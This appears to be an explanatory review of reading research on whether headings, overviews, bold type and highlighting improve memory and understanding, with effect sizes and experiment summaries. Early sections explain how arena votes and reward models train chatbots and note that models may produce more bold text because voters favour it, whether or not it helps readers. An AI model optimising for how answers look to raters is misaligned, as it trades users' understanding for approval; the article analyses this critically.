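# Does structured formatting help readers understand? Evidence from information design research, and what it says about AI systems trained on preferences

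## What is structured formatting, and how is its effect on readers measured?

Structured formatting is visible layout that marks a text's organisation, such as headings, lists, bold type, spacing and tables. Guides to clear writing commonly recommend it, and AI chatbots use it heavily. This is partly because developers train chatbots on judgments about which of two answers is better, and formatted answers tend to win. But a reader may prefer an answer for its look and be unable to explain its contents ten minutes later. Psychologists and instructional designers have tested how layout affects readers since at least the 1950s, so there is evidence on whether formatting helps understanding that does not come from preference judgments.

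### How votes become training signals

An arena is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. On Compar:IA, which the French government runs, a user types a question, reads two answers side by side, may continue the conversation, and then votes for one model or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of its decisive French-language votes. They point out that arena rankings measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy or technical capability. To turn votes into a ranking they use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a score *s* and sets the chance that A beats B at

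$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even contest. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Developers commonly use the same formula to train a reward model, except that each score now belongs to a single answer. The reward model learns from many pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. An LLM judge does a similar job without special training. It is a language model prompted with a question and two answers and told to pick the better one. LLM judges are cheap, so developers use them both to grade chatbots and to produce more preference pairs. Nobody in this process has to check what a reader learned.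 If voters favour bold text, for whatever reason, bold text can earn a higher score and the chatbot will produce more of it.

### Layout, wording and order

Reading researchers usually speak of signals, which *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes* (Lorch, 1989) defines as writing devices that emphasise parts of a text's content or structure without adding content. The paper's list includes titles, headings, previews, summaries, numbering, phrases such as "in summary", and typographic cues such as underlining, boldface or colour. Signals and structured formatting overlap but are not the same, since a phrase like "in summary" is a signal that involves no formatting.

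An editor who "formats" a paragraph often changes more than its look. Here is an invented example, about an invented tablet, set first as a paragraph:

> Take one tablet when you wake up, with a full glass of water. Stay upright for 30 minutes afterwards, because a tablet that sticks in the throat can burn it. Eat nothing during those 30 minutes, because food stops the drug from reaching the blood. If you miss a day, take one tablet the next morning, not two.

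And here it is with headings and bullets:

> **How to take it**
> - One tablet on waking, with a full glass of water
> - Stay upright for 30 minutes
> - Eat nothing for 30 minutes
>
> **Missed a day?**
> - Take one tablet the next morning, not two
>
> **Risks**
> - Burns to the throat
> - Less of the drug reaches the blood

A reader who forgot yesterday's tablet and wants to know what to do would probably find the answer faster in the bulleted version, because the heading leads straight to it. A reader who has flu, cannot sit up, and wonders whether to take this morning's tablet needs to know why staying upright matters. The paragraph links staying upright to the burnt throat. The bullets contain both facts but not the link, so the reader has to guess which risk goes with which rule. The bulleted version would therefore do better on search time but worse at explaining why a step matters.

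That loss can't be attributed to the bullets, however, since the editor also deleted "because" twice and moved the reasons to the end. A third version could keep the four original sentences in order and add only bullets and headings. Readers might be able to search that version quickly and still follow its reasoning, although someone who jumps to one heading could miss a reason under another.

### Remembering a text and understanding it

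The flu question is harder than the missed-tablet question, and the psychologist Walter Kintsch's account of reading gives a reason. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson distinguish the textbase from the situation model. The textbase is the reader's representation of what the text states. It has a fine level, where individual ideas connect to one another, and a coarse level, the macrostructure, where whole sections relate to topics. The situation model is a mental model of what the text describes, which readers build by combining the text with what they already know.

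Their example is a lesson on the heart. Two of its sentences explain that blood flows from the upper chambers to the lower ones through valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader with only a textbase could repeat those sentences or say that they are about valves, but could not correctly infer how the heart works, for instance what happens when a valve fails to close. Those inferences require a mental picture of the chambers and where the valves sit between them.

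Headings bear most directly on the macrostructure. The heart lesson's five subheadings form its outline, and a reader could learn that outline perfectly without understanding how a valve works. Layout therefore plausibly helps memory more readily than understanding, but a good heading can also aid understanding by bringing to mind the knowledge a reader needs to make sense of a section.

### What experimenters measure

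*Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing* (Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley, 2012) describes the usual experiment, in which one group reads a text with headings, another reads the same text without them, and both take a memory test. The measured effect depends a lot on which test is used.

In free recall, readers report everything they remember, with no prompts. In cued recall, they get a prompt, such as "What must you do for 30 minutes after taking the tablet?" In a recognition test, they only have to identify a statement from the text. Lemarié and colleagues note that headings typically don't affect recognition, while several studies found that they improve free recall. Their explanation is that headings convey organisation, which may matter little for recognising a single statement.

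Two measures of memory can also give different results within one experiment. In *Effects of Number Signals on Reading and Recall*, Lorch and Chen gave 120 college-age readers two texts with ten target sentences each. Half of the readers saw numbers in front of those sentences. Half of all the readers were tested with free recall and the other half with cued recall. According to Lorch's later review, the numbers improved free recall but did not change cued recall. If the experimenters had used only cued recall, they would have concluded that numbering has no effect on memory.

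Comprehension questions require a reader to infer, explain or apply something, though not every question on a "comprehension test" does. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, advise that multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in-the-blank questions are often better for testing the textbase, while essays and open short answers are often better for testing the situation model, with exceptions both ways. A reader may also have understood a point but forgotten it by the time of the test, so Lorch suggested leaving the text in front of readers while they answer. In 1989 he could find hardly any research that separated comprehension from memory, and none for most devices.

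Transfer tests go furthest beyond the text, because readers must use what they read to solve a problem it did not state. Mautone and Mayer (2001), in *Signaling as a cognitive guide in multimedia learning*, taught students how aeroplanes achieve lift. The students then wrote an explanation, which tested retention, and solved five new problems, such as how to design a plane that achieves lift faster. The flu question is also a small transfer problem.

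Researchers also ask readers to summarize a text, then score the summaries on whether they include the main points, but layout can mislead readers about which points those are. In an experiment that Lemarié and colleagues describe, a row of asterisks before a paragraph made readers much more likely to pick out statements from that paragraph as important, even when the paragraph was a subordinate one. A well-organized summary may therefore reflect the text's formatting and leave out its argument.

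Search time is how long readers take to find a given fact, often in a text they have not seen before. Experimenters also record accuracy. Search time is a good measure for manuals and reference pages, but a reader can find a fact quickly without understanding the text around it.

Reading time is harder to interpret. Lorch and Chen's readers slowed down at numbered sentences, apparently because they paid them more attention. In other work that Lorch reviewed, readers sped up at topic sentences when an overview had already introduced the topics. Lorch counted both effects as help, so reading time means little without a test score. Kintsch and Rawson also caution that measures taken during reading stay close to the mental process but can disturb it, while later tests capture what lasts but are affected by forgetting and by guesswork during the test.

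Finally, experimenters can ask readers how clear a text was, how well they understood it, or which version they prefer. Arena votes are this kind of measure. Readers can prefer a version without having learned anything from it, and their sense of having understood it is not a safe substitute for a test. Wolfe and Bowdle report that students tend to judge their own understanding inaccurately but do better after a delay, when memory for the text's statements has faded and they must rely more on their situation model. Arenas have no built-in delay of this kind before users vote.

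### How large is a difference?

Studies use tests with different scales, so researchers convert their results to effect sizes. The most common, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average.

Say readers of a plain text average 60 marks out of 100 and readers of a formatted version average 64. If the standard deviation is 10 marks, *d* is (64 − 60) / 10 = 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the formatted text does better than about 66% of the plain-text readers. If the standard deviation is 20, the same four-mark difference gives a *d* of 0.2, and the share falls to about 58%. Some studies report *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.

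In *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, Mayer (2023) counts effect sizes above 0.40 as educationally important, and reports a median of 0.70 for signalling across 28 tests by his own research group. That is a large effect, but the lessons combined words with pictures, many of them used speech, and "signalling" covered arrows and vocal stress as well as headings, so the median doesn't estimate the effect of bullets on a page of text.

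Studies of votes instead use win odds, the chance that an answer wins divided by the chance that it loses. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher win odds, which would turn an even contest into roughly 54 to 46. This figure is not comparable to a *d* for comprehension, because win odds measure which answers people choose, not how well they understand them.

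### What a fair comparison holds constant

To learn what layout does, an experimenter has to change the layout without changing the words. This is easy with most signals. Lorch noted that researchers usually create the unsignalled version of a text by deleting the signals, and the remaining text is still complete. But deleting a logical connective such as "because" usually breaks the sentence, so someone has to rewrite it. Lorch left connectives off his list of signals for this reason, and because they mainly state content.

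Many experiments combine visible formatting with wording that signals structure. Mautone and Mayer's signalled lesson had section headings, a preview paragraph and pointer words such as "because" and "as a result". Students who received it solved significantly more of the transfer problems. This was true when the lesson was printed and also when it was only spoken, with no layout to see. The result is good evidence for making structure explicit, but it cannot show how much the visible headings contributed.

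Differences in length and order also make it hard to isolate the effect of formatting. In Mayer's summary, deleting extraneous material improved learning in 18 of 19 tests, with a median *d* of 0.86, a larger effect than he found for signalling. If a bulleted version is also shorter, brevity alone could explain its success. Kintsch and Rawson describe an experiment by David Kieras in which people read short texts and wrote down the main idea. Their answers leaned towards the first sentence, even when it did not express the theme. Moving a text's warnings to the top can therefore change what readers think the text is about, whatever its formatting.

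Even a plain heading can add information to a text. "Pandas" only names a topic, but "Air Flow: Air Moves Faster across Top of Wing", a heading from Mautone and Mayer's lesson, states a conclusion. Some experimenters repeat the heading's words in the section's first sentence so that the group without headings gets the same facts. Lemarié and colleagues point out that if the control text also loses the white space around the headings, researchers can't tell whether the headings or the space caused a difference in results.

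Arena votes have none of these controls. Two models write different answers, and the longer answer tends to have more bold text and lists. Zilinskas and colleagues adjust for such differences statistically, but they warn that the remaining associations do not show that presentation caused the votes.

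## Do headings and overviews improve understanding and memory?

Headings help readers remember which topics a text covered and how the author arranged them, but usually do little to help them remember the details under each topic. It is less certain whether headings help people understand a text. The results depend heavily on what information the headings contain.

### How a heading could help

Lorch, Lemarié and Chen (2013), in *Signaling topic structure via headings or preview sentences*, gave students a 1,440-word text about energy problems. Headings in bold capitals introduced three main topics, including "Environmental damage". Smaller underlined headings introduced thirteen subtopics, such as "Oil spills" and "Acid rain".

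A reader who reaches the heading "Acid rain" might first recall what they already know about it, which makes the next sentences easier to interpret. The heading also signals that the previous subtopic, radioactive waste, is finished and that new facts belong to a different one. Its smaller type shows that acid rain is one kind of environmental damage, on the same level as oil spills. When the reader later tries to recall the text, the headings can act as retrieval cues. The reader thinks of environmental damage, then its subtopics, then the facts under each.

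The evidence that headings activate knowledge comes mostly from studies of titles. In experiments that Lorch reviewed, students read passages about familiar things, such as washing clothes, in wording so abstract that the subject was hard to guess. Students who saw a title before reading recalled more than those who saw it only afterwards or not at all, which suggests that the title did more than help them retrieve what they had read. Wiley and Rayner (2000), in *Effects of titles on the processing of text and lexically ambiguous words*, tracked readers' eyes and found that titles also helped during reading. Readers given a title looked back less often and paused for less time at the ends of sentences. But Lorch found that a title has little or no effect on how much readers remember when the text makes its subject obvious, as most prose does.

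Research on overviews supports the idea that they act as retrieval cues. In a 1985 experiment that Lorch describes, readers given an overview recalled something about more topics, but they did not recall more about each of those topics. This would be expected if readers use the overview as a list of topics to search their memory for.

An overview can contain the same labels as a set of headings, but readers meet them at a different time. Lemarié and colleagues point out that an overview shows the text's whole organisation at once, while readers have to piece it together from headings. But a heading appears just when the reader needs the relevant knowledge, and an overview may come too early for that.

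### What readers remember

In 1989, Lorch could conclude firmly only that headings modestly aid memory for a text and speed up the search for particular facts. The experiments differed so much in their texts, readers and tests that he considered most other questions open, including whether headings help weak readers more than strong ones.

Signals such as headings and overviews might help readers remember one part of a text at the expense of the parts no signal points to. For overviews and summaries, Lorch found some evidence that readers remembered the signalled main ideas better and the rest about as well as they did without the signals. In four experiments by Hartley and Trueman, cued recall of main ideas was 7% higher with an overview, and recall of other content didn't change. When clearly written texts had titles, though, readers remembered more of what related to the title and less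 of what did not. The evidence on headings was unclear. Two studies found better memory even for content less relevant to the headings, but few experimenters had carefully separated the two kinds of content.

*Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text* (Lorch and Lorch, 1996) reports two experiments with 139 college students, who read a text with or without headings, overviews and summaries and then wrote down what they remembered. The signals had no effect on recall when the text had a simple topic structure, but they did when the structure was complex. Signals often left the total amount recalled unchanged but systematically changed which parts students recalled. Headings may therefore not help readers remember a short text with two or three obvious topics. *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization* (1996) reports that the effect of headings on recall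 also depends on how well readers know the topics.

These comparisons don't show whether the visible layout helped readers or just the extra statement of the topic. Lorch, Lemarié and Chen came closer to answering this with the energy texts. They had 134 students read either the version with headings or a version in which ordinary sentences gave the same information in the same places, such as "Another environmental problem is oil spills". The students were reading to understand, and knew that a memory test would follow. In the test, they were given the three main topics and had to list the subtopics under each. Students who had seen headings listed an average of 4.33 of the 13 subtopics, compared with 3.15 for those who had seen preview sentences, a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations.

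The researchers credit the headings' visual prominence, since the preview sentences gave the same information. They acknowledge that a heading differs from a sentence in more than its typeface, and that a fuller test would also print some of the preview sentences in bold. Even the students with headings forgot two-thirds of the subtopics. On a second test, of 13 factual details, students averaged 5.51 with headings and 5.21 with preview sentences, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers had suspected that headings might draw attention away from details, but found no sign of it.

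### Better strategy or easier reading?

There are two explanations for why headings improve memory for topics. According to the strategy account, headings prompt students to build a mental outline and use it to organize facts. Without headings, many students read sentence by sentence and pay little attention to how the topics fit together. According to the encoding account, students try to build the outline with or without headings, and headings make this easier.

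Lorch and Lorch (1995), in *Effects of Organizational Signals on Text-Processing Strategies*, compared these accounts by reminding some students of a text's topics when they were asked to recall it. The students had read the text with headings, overviews, summaries or no signals. A reminder should help readers of the plain text a lot if they had organised the facts by topic and then forgotten some of the topics, but only a little if they had never organised the facts that way. The reminder helped much more after each of the three signalled versions than after the plain one, which favours the strategy account. The result isn't conclusive, because a reader who tried to build an outline and did it badly would also get little from a reminder.

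If headings work by prompting a strategy, teaching the strategy directly should have the same effect. Sanchez, Lorch and Lorch (2001), in *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies*, gave college students a text on twelve topics. They trained half of the students to outline the text mentally as they read and to use the outline to recall it. Half of the students got headings. Students who had the training, the headings or both remembered the topics and their order better than students who had neither. So readers can get this benefit without headings if they know to look for a text's structure.

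In a second experiment with the energy texts, Lorch and colleagues told 120 students in advance that they would have to write an outline, so everyone had a reason to look for topics. The outlines could include up to 17 topics.

| Version of the text | Topics in outline, text available | Topics in outline, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| No signals | 11.75 | 9.15 |
| Preview sentences | 15.50 | 10.40 |
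| Headings | 16.20 | 12.35 |

Across both conditions, headings no longer had a reliable advantage over preview sentences. This fits the strategy account, since readers who are already looking for topics don't need bold type to notice them. But headings still outperformed plain text (*d* = 1.16), as did preview sentences (*d* = 0.76). The encoding account explains this more easily, because all of these students already had a reason to look for the structure. Both accounts are probably partly right.

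The 1.16 is less impressive than it looks, because students who had the headed text in front of them could score almost full marks by copying out the headings. The researchers made the plain version by deleting the headings and preview sentences, so its readers had to name each topic themselves.

Eye movements show more directly what readers do. In *Effects of topic headings on text processing*, Hyönä and Lorch (2004) tracked adults' eye movements as they read two texts, one with a heading at each change of topic and one without. Headings made the sentences that introduced new topics easier to process, both on the first pass and when readers looked back later. This fits either account, since less effort at those sentences could free readers to relate the topics to one another, or could simply mean that readers already knew the topic from the heading. Readers also mentioned more topics in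 the summaries they wrote afterwards, but that doesn't show that they understood the topics better.

### Tests of understanding

Of the work covered in Lorch's review, studies by Mayer and his colleagues came closest to testing whether headings improve comprehension. They added a combination of signals to scientific texts to stress the main concepts and how they related. Readers of those versions recalled more of the concepts and solved problems better, but were no better at recognising individual facts. As with Mautone and Mayer's aeroplane lesson, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from headings.

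Prinz-Weiß and König (2023) isolated the effect of headings in *Caption it! The impact of headings on learning from texts*. They asked 51 university students to read five texts of about 500 words each on science topics the students knew very little about, such as diatoms (a kind of alga) and El Niño. One group's texts had a question in bold above each paragraph but were otherwise the same. After reading all five texts, the students answered three detail questions and three inference questions on each. One detail question asked for the name of the thick layer of dead diatoms on the seabed. Inference questions required students to connect information about processes, relationships or differences.

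Students with headings averaged 1.54 out of 3 on the inference questions, against 0.82 for students without them (*d* = 1.00). On the detail questions they averaged 1.82 against 1.50, a difference that was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.52). The two groups spent the same time per word, so extra study time doesn't explain the gain in comprehension.

This is the opposite of the usual expectation that headings help memory more than understanding. Prinz-Weiß and König offer a plausible reason. Their headings were questions about relations and processes, which the inference questions also tested, so the headings may have shown students what to study. The researchers suggest testing whether headings that ask about names and numbers improve memory for details instead. The result may not extend to the short topic labels that most texts use.

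The sample was also small, at 51 readers, so a *d* of 1.00 is compatible with a true effect from about 0.4 to 1.6. A true effect of 0.5 on details would fail to reach significance more than half the time, so the experiment is weak evidence that headings don't affect memory for details.

Before they saw any questions, the students predicted how many they would get right. Those without headings overestimated their comprehension by 0.42 of a question per text, while those with headings were nearly accurate on average. Prinz-Weiß and König suggest that headings help people monitor their understanding. A simpler possible explanation is that the students with headings were more accurate mainly because they had understood more. The two groups made similar predictions, 1.44 and 1.24 correct answers, but differed much more in their actual scores.

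QuikScan, a format that places short summaries throughout a document as numbered lists, has even larger effects. Matching numbers in the body show where the author discusses each point in full. *QuikScan Formatting as a Means to Improve Text Recall* (van der Meij, van der Meij and Farkas, 2012) compared text with and without the format. In the first experiment, 41 university students answered ten open questions after reading. QuikScan improved recall overall, mainly on higher-order questions (*d* = 1.24). In the second, 58 students wrote a summary and answered four questions. QuikScan readers included more of the text in their summaries, and the effect on higher-order questions was again large (*d* = 1.27).

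van der Meij and van der Meij (2012), in *Improving text recall with multiple summaries*, set a harder comparison. The control text had a structured abstract, so both groups of readers got some kind of summary. Forty psychology students read about flashbulb memory, the vivid memory people have of hearing shocking news. Those with QuikScan did better on questions about facts, comprehension and higher-order information, with an overall *d* of 1.57. Yet the two groups did not differ in how comprehensible, well structured or interesting they found the text.

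These effects are too large to attribute to layout. A QuikScan reader reads the main ideas at least twice, in a summary and in the body. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the summaries helped students form a mental outline or simply repeated the topics. A fair test of the layout would give the control group the same summaries written as plain paragraphs.

### What the pooled estimates include

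A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, which should make it steadier than any single small study. According to *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial*, a German review for teachers from TUM Clearinghouse, a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues pooled 103 studies with 12,201 participants and found that signals in learning materials improved retention (*g* = 0.53) and transfer (*g* = 0.33). *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (Alpizar, Adesope and Wong, 2020) pooled 29 studies with 2,726 participants and found an effect of *d* = 0.38 on learning outcomes of all kinds.

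None of these numbers is an estimate of the effect of headings. Schneider and colleagues included arrows, coloured parts of diagrams, spotlights, flashing and spoken emphasis. Alpizar and colleagues sorted signals into colour contrasts, zooms and similar effects, shapes such as arrows, animated characters that point, highlighted text, and combinations of these, with no separate category for headings. They also found that results varied far more between studies than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular signal.

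The closest estimate comes from Schneider and colleagues' analysis, which has a subgroup for devices that structure a text, such as headings or bold words. For this subgroup, *g* was 0.71 for retention, from 57 comparisons, and 0.35 for transfer, from only nine. The retention figure is well supported but combines headings with other devices. It also looks large compared with the "modest" benefit in Lorch's review. Experiments that test mainly the content these devices point to would show larger effects than experiments that score everything a reader recalls, and the average combines both.

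Across Schneider and colleagues' whole collection of studies, learners spent longer on materials with signals (*g* = 0.30). Some of the average gain in learning may therefore come from extra study time. A designer might be happy with that, but it is different from learning more in the same time.

### Vague, partial and misleading headings

Lemarié and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to ask what headings do in general, because headings carry different kinds of information. On their theory, every heading marks a boundary, gives the section a label and stands out from the text around it. Headings differ in whether they also identify the topic, the section's function, its place in a sequence and its level in a hierarchy. Here is how some of their examples come out:

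| Heading | Topic | Function | Sequence | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Spills | Yes | No | No | No |
| Introduction | No | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1.2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chapter 2: Air Pollution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The theory predicts that a heading will affect readers if its information is relevant to their goal and easy to use. A heading such as "Section 1.2" doesn't remind readers of what they know about air pollution, so it should do little for comprehension, though it may help someone follow a cross-reference. The theory also predicts that a heading will have less influence over a long section than a short one, because it is less closely connected to any particular sentence.

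To test the theory, Lorch, Lemarié and their colleagues ran experiments that varied one kind of information at a time. Readers found target sentences much faster when headings named the topics. They wrote better outlines when the section numbers showed a hierarchy, but found a numbered section faster when the numbers ran in a simple sequence. In another experiment, students read a long text under time pressure and recalled its main points. Every section had a numbered heading, but for one group the researchers replaced two of the headings with the word "summary". That group recalled more from those two sections, so even a heading that names no topic can help a reader in a hurry.

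These results support the claim that different information has different effects. They are less useful for estimating how much readers gain in ordinary reading, because the researchers mostly chose tasks for which the information was highly relevant. The researchers measured search, outlining and recall, and left open whether a heading that states a conclusion improves understanding more than one that only names a topic.

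Headings that give the wrong emphasis can distort what readers take from a text. Lemarié and colleagues describe several experiments in which researchers wrote texts with two competing themes and gave them a title that favoured one. Readers organised their memory around that theme and recalled less about the other. In experiments by Dooling and his colleagues, a title that named a familiar subject led readers to "remember" statements that the text did not contain. These texts were specially written, but titles can cause a similar problem in workplace documents. When titles covered only part of a document's content, users failed to identify the topics they left out.

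Accurate headings can also have this effect if only some sections have them. In *Effects of headings on text summarization* (Lorch and colleagues, 2001), college students and younger pupils summarised texts in which all, half or none of the subtopics had headings. They were more likely to include a topic with a heading when only half of the topics had headings than when all of them did. They included topics without headings less often when half of the topics had headings than when none did.

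## Does bold or highlighted text improve memory, and for what?

Bold type and highlighting improve memory for the words they mark, as long as the writer marks few words and chooses them well. They often don't affect memory for the rest of the text, but they can make it worse, much as headings did when only half of a text's topics had them. The evidence that they improve understanding is less consistent.

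### Why marked words are easier to remember

The usual explanation is the isolation effect, in which people remember an item better when it differs from the items around it. Someone who studies a list of nine animals and one tool will probably remember the tool, which would not stand out in a list of ten tools. A bold phrase stands out in a plain paragraph in the same way. Readers look at it sooner or for longer, and when they later try to recall the page, they can more easily tell the phrase apart from the rest. *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* (Beege, Nebel and colleagues, 2020) cites eye-tracking research in which visual cues drew learners' eyes to the most important information and reduced time spent on less relevant areas.

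If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink as the marks multiply. Here is an invented passage of 40 words with two of them, or 5%, in bold:

> The boiler fills from the blue valve. Open it slowly until the gauge reads one bar, then close it. Never open the **red valve** while the boiler is hot. Bleed the radiators each autumn, starting downstairs, and check the gauge.

And here it is with 20 words, or 50%, in bold:

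> The boiler fills from the **blue valve**. **Open it slowly** until the gauge reads **one bar**, then **close** it. **Never open the red valve** while the boiler is **hot**. **Bleed the radiators** each autumn, starting downstairs, and **check the gauge**.

In the first version, only the warning about the red valve is bold, so readers can see where to look. In the second, the warning is one of eight bold passages, so the bolding doesn't distinguish the instruction that prevents an accident from the routine ones.

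The first version also has a weakness, because a reader in a hurry might remember "red valve" and forget "never". Marking the whole ten-word warning would be better. Ten words is a quarter of this passage but only 2.5% of a 400-word page, where the warning would still stand out.

### How much marking is too much?

Lorch, Lorch and Klusewitz (1995) compared light and heavy typographic cueing. Their study is the main evidence for the claim that people are less likely to remember marked text when it isn't distinctive. In *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques* (2013), Dunlosky, Rawson and colleagues use that claim to explain why highlighting most of a page does students little good.

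Less direct evidence suggests the same thing. *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading* (Mason, Ronconi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1974 experiment by Fowler and Barker in which students who highlighted more of a text did worse on the test. This is only a correlation. Students who can't tell what matters may both highlight more and learn less.

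The pattern also depends on the kind of signal. In a third experiment in their 1996 paper, Lorch and Lorch signalled all, half or none of a text's topics. Students recalled the signalled topics equally well whether half or all of the topics had signals. These signals probably didn't work by standing out, because then they should have worked better when fewer topics had them. Headings and overviews also give readers an outline, which is still useful when it covers every topic. Bold words scattered through a paragraph don't form an outline, so they depend more on contrast.

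These studies don't establish what percentage of a text can safely be marked. Beege and colleagues marked almost a quarter of the words in a text and still found a benefit, while Mason and colleagues marked 34 pieces of information in a text of about 1,000 words and found no overall effect. But there is no reason to expect memory to keep improving as the amount of bold text rises, even though arena voters tend to favour answers with more of it.

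### What happens to the unmarked text

Marking some words could draw attention away from the others. Lorch concluded in 1989 that virtually every kind of signal improves memory for the information it marks, and often leaves memory for the rest unaffected. But an older experiment on printed text found that marking could affect memory for the unmarked words, depending on the style used.

In that experiment, people had three minutes to read a passage with its key material in capitals, bold or ordinary type, and then took separate tests on the key material and the rest. Some also took a pre-test before reading. Cueing the key material with capitals or bold raised scores on it, except among people whose pre-test had asked about the rest. Readers of the capitals version did worse on the rest than readers of the plain version, but readers of the bold version did not. The gain from capitals therefore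 came partly from drawing attention away from the rest of the text, while bold seemed to help without doing so.

Students who read Lorch and Lorch's half-signalled text recalled its unsignalled topics less well than students who read the same topics in a text with no signals. Readers seem to have taken a missing signal to mean that the topic mattered less.

A designer could accept that loss if the marked material is what readers need. In the boiler passage, forgetting to start downstairs matters much less than opening the red valve. The loss is more serious when a writer marks words because they look like key terms and leaves an important qualification in plain type.

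As with headings, a total score can hide such a trade-off, and a test that covers only marked material will make the cue seem more helpful than it is.

### Highlighting by experts and by learners

Writers choose what to bold in a textbook, and chatbots do so in their answers, but students also mark texts themselves. Researchers have studied both kinds of marking. In 2022, Ponce, Mayer and Méndez published a meta-analysis of 85 effect sizes from 36 articles dating from 1938 to 2019. The experiments compared students who read a highlighted text, or were asked to highlight it, with students who read it without any highlighting.

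| Who highlighted | Memory | Comprehension | College students | School students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Learner | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The two lowest figures, for learners' comprehension and for school students who did their own highlighting, were not reliably different from zero. The other figures show modest but useful gains. The result for instructors' highlighting is the strongest evidence that marking words can improve comprehension as well as memory. In those texts, someone who knew the material had picked out the important parts, so the result may not hold for bold type applied with less care.

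Dunlosky and colleagues sound much more negative. They reviewed ten study techniques and put highlighting among the five with the lowest utility, along with rereading. They were judging students' own highlighting, which explains part of the disagreement. For that kind of highlighting, the meta-analysis also found only a modest gain in memory and no reliable gain in comprehension.

Effect sizes and utility ratings also measure different things. An effect size compares highlighting with just reading, while a utility rating reflects whether a technique is worth recommending across many kinds of students, materials and tests. Highlighting can beat plain reading by a third of a standard deviation and still be a poor choice, because the student could have spent the time on practice tests, which the review rated highly.

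Pooling also matters because an experiment with 50 students in each group would miss a true effect of 0.36 more than half the time. A reviewer who reads such experiments one by one will therefore see many that found no effect. But the pooled average hides the difference between students who highlight well and those who highlight badly.

That difference is probably the main reason instructors' highlighting does better. Mason and colleagues had a reading expert sort the important information in a text about stem cells into three levels of importance. Students who did their own highlighting marked ideas at all three levels about equally often (59% of the fundamental ideas, 65% of those on the second level and 62% of those on the third). Students whose choices were closer to the expert's did better on factual questions and on transfer, though stronger readers might have both chosen better and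 scored better for other reasons.

### Does highlighting work on a screen?

According to Mason and colleagues, all but one of the studies in the meta-analysis used paper. They ran their own experiment online, with university students who read the 1,028-word stem cell text with the expert's highlighting, with a tool to highlight it themselves, or with neither. The students took a test immediately after reading, and 170 of them took a second test two weeks later.

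| Average score | Expert's highlighting | Own highlighting | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, immediate (of 17) | 12.52 | 12.61 | 12.50 |
| Inference questions, immediate (of 8) | 6.12 | 6.18 | 5.82 |
| Transfer, immediate (of 12) | 6.20 | 5.95 | 6.36 |
| Factual questions, two weeks later | 11.03 | 10.16 | 10.42 |
| Inference questions, two weeks later | 5.61 | 5.51 | 5.37 |
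| Transfer, two weeks later | 5.34 | 5.88 | 6.37 |

The researchers found no overall effect of either kind of highlighting on any of these measures. The expert's highlighting did surprisingly poorly, given that all but one of the questions tested information it covered. On transfer, the students without highlighting had the highest averages both times. That gap could be due to chance, but the scores are not evidence that highlighting helped students apply what they had read.

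Students who did their own highlighting also spent longer on the text, averaging almost 13 minutes compared with about 9 for those who only read it, but showed no measurable benefit.

The researchers removed 23 students from the comparison group because they had highlighted or taken notes without being told to. This kept the conditions distinct, but the 50 students who remained may have differed from the other groups in how they usually study.

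Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel tested whether a document reader that limits how many words a person can highlight affects reading comprehension (University of Waterloo, *Less highlighting equals more learning*, 2024). Israel Hayom's *To better study, limit your use of markers, study suggests* (2024) reports that people who could highlight at most 150 words scored 11% higher on comprehension than people with no limit.

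This fits the idea that marks become less useful as their number grows, but it has another explanation. Someone who can mark only 150 words has to decide whether each sentence is worth marking, which requires thinking about what the text means. The gain may come from making those decisions. If so, readers won't get the same gain when a writer uses bold sparingly, because the writer has already made the decisions for them.

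### Do cues help more when a text is hard to read?

A struggling reader has less attention to spare for working out what matters, so it seems reasonable that cues would help most with difficult material. Beege and colleagues tested one version of this idea with 138 university students and a 1,340-word text about tsunamis. Half of the students saw the main concepts highlighted in red, which covered 315 words, or 23.5% of the text. Within each group, half read the text in Arial, a plain and legible font, and half in Mistral, a script-like font that pilot participants had rated the least readable of 22.

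After reading, the students spent 25 minutes on unrelated tasks so that the tests would measure more than what was still fresh in their minds. They then took tests of retention and transfer. For one transfer question, they had to calculate the speed of a tsunami with a formula they had read.

| Font | Marking | Retention (of 63) | Transfer (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | Red | 38.74 | 12.74 |
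| Legible | None | 37.89 | 11.46 |
| Hard to read | Red | 36.55 | 11.94 |
| Hard to read | None | 37.19 | 10.51 |

The marking improved transfer by 1.28 points in the legible font and 1.43 in the less legible one, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations overall. The two gains are far too close to support the idea that cues help more when the font is hard to read. However, the experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed a modest difference.

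The study also tested only one kind of difficulty, a hard-to-read font. Students found the Mistral version more exhausting, but they didn't learn significantly less from it, so there was no clear learning loss for the red marks to reduce. Beege and colleagues suggest that the font made students monitor their learning more carefully, which may have offset the extra strain. The result could be different for a text that is hard because its ideas are complicated.

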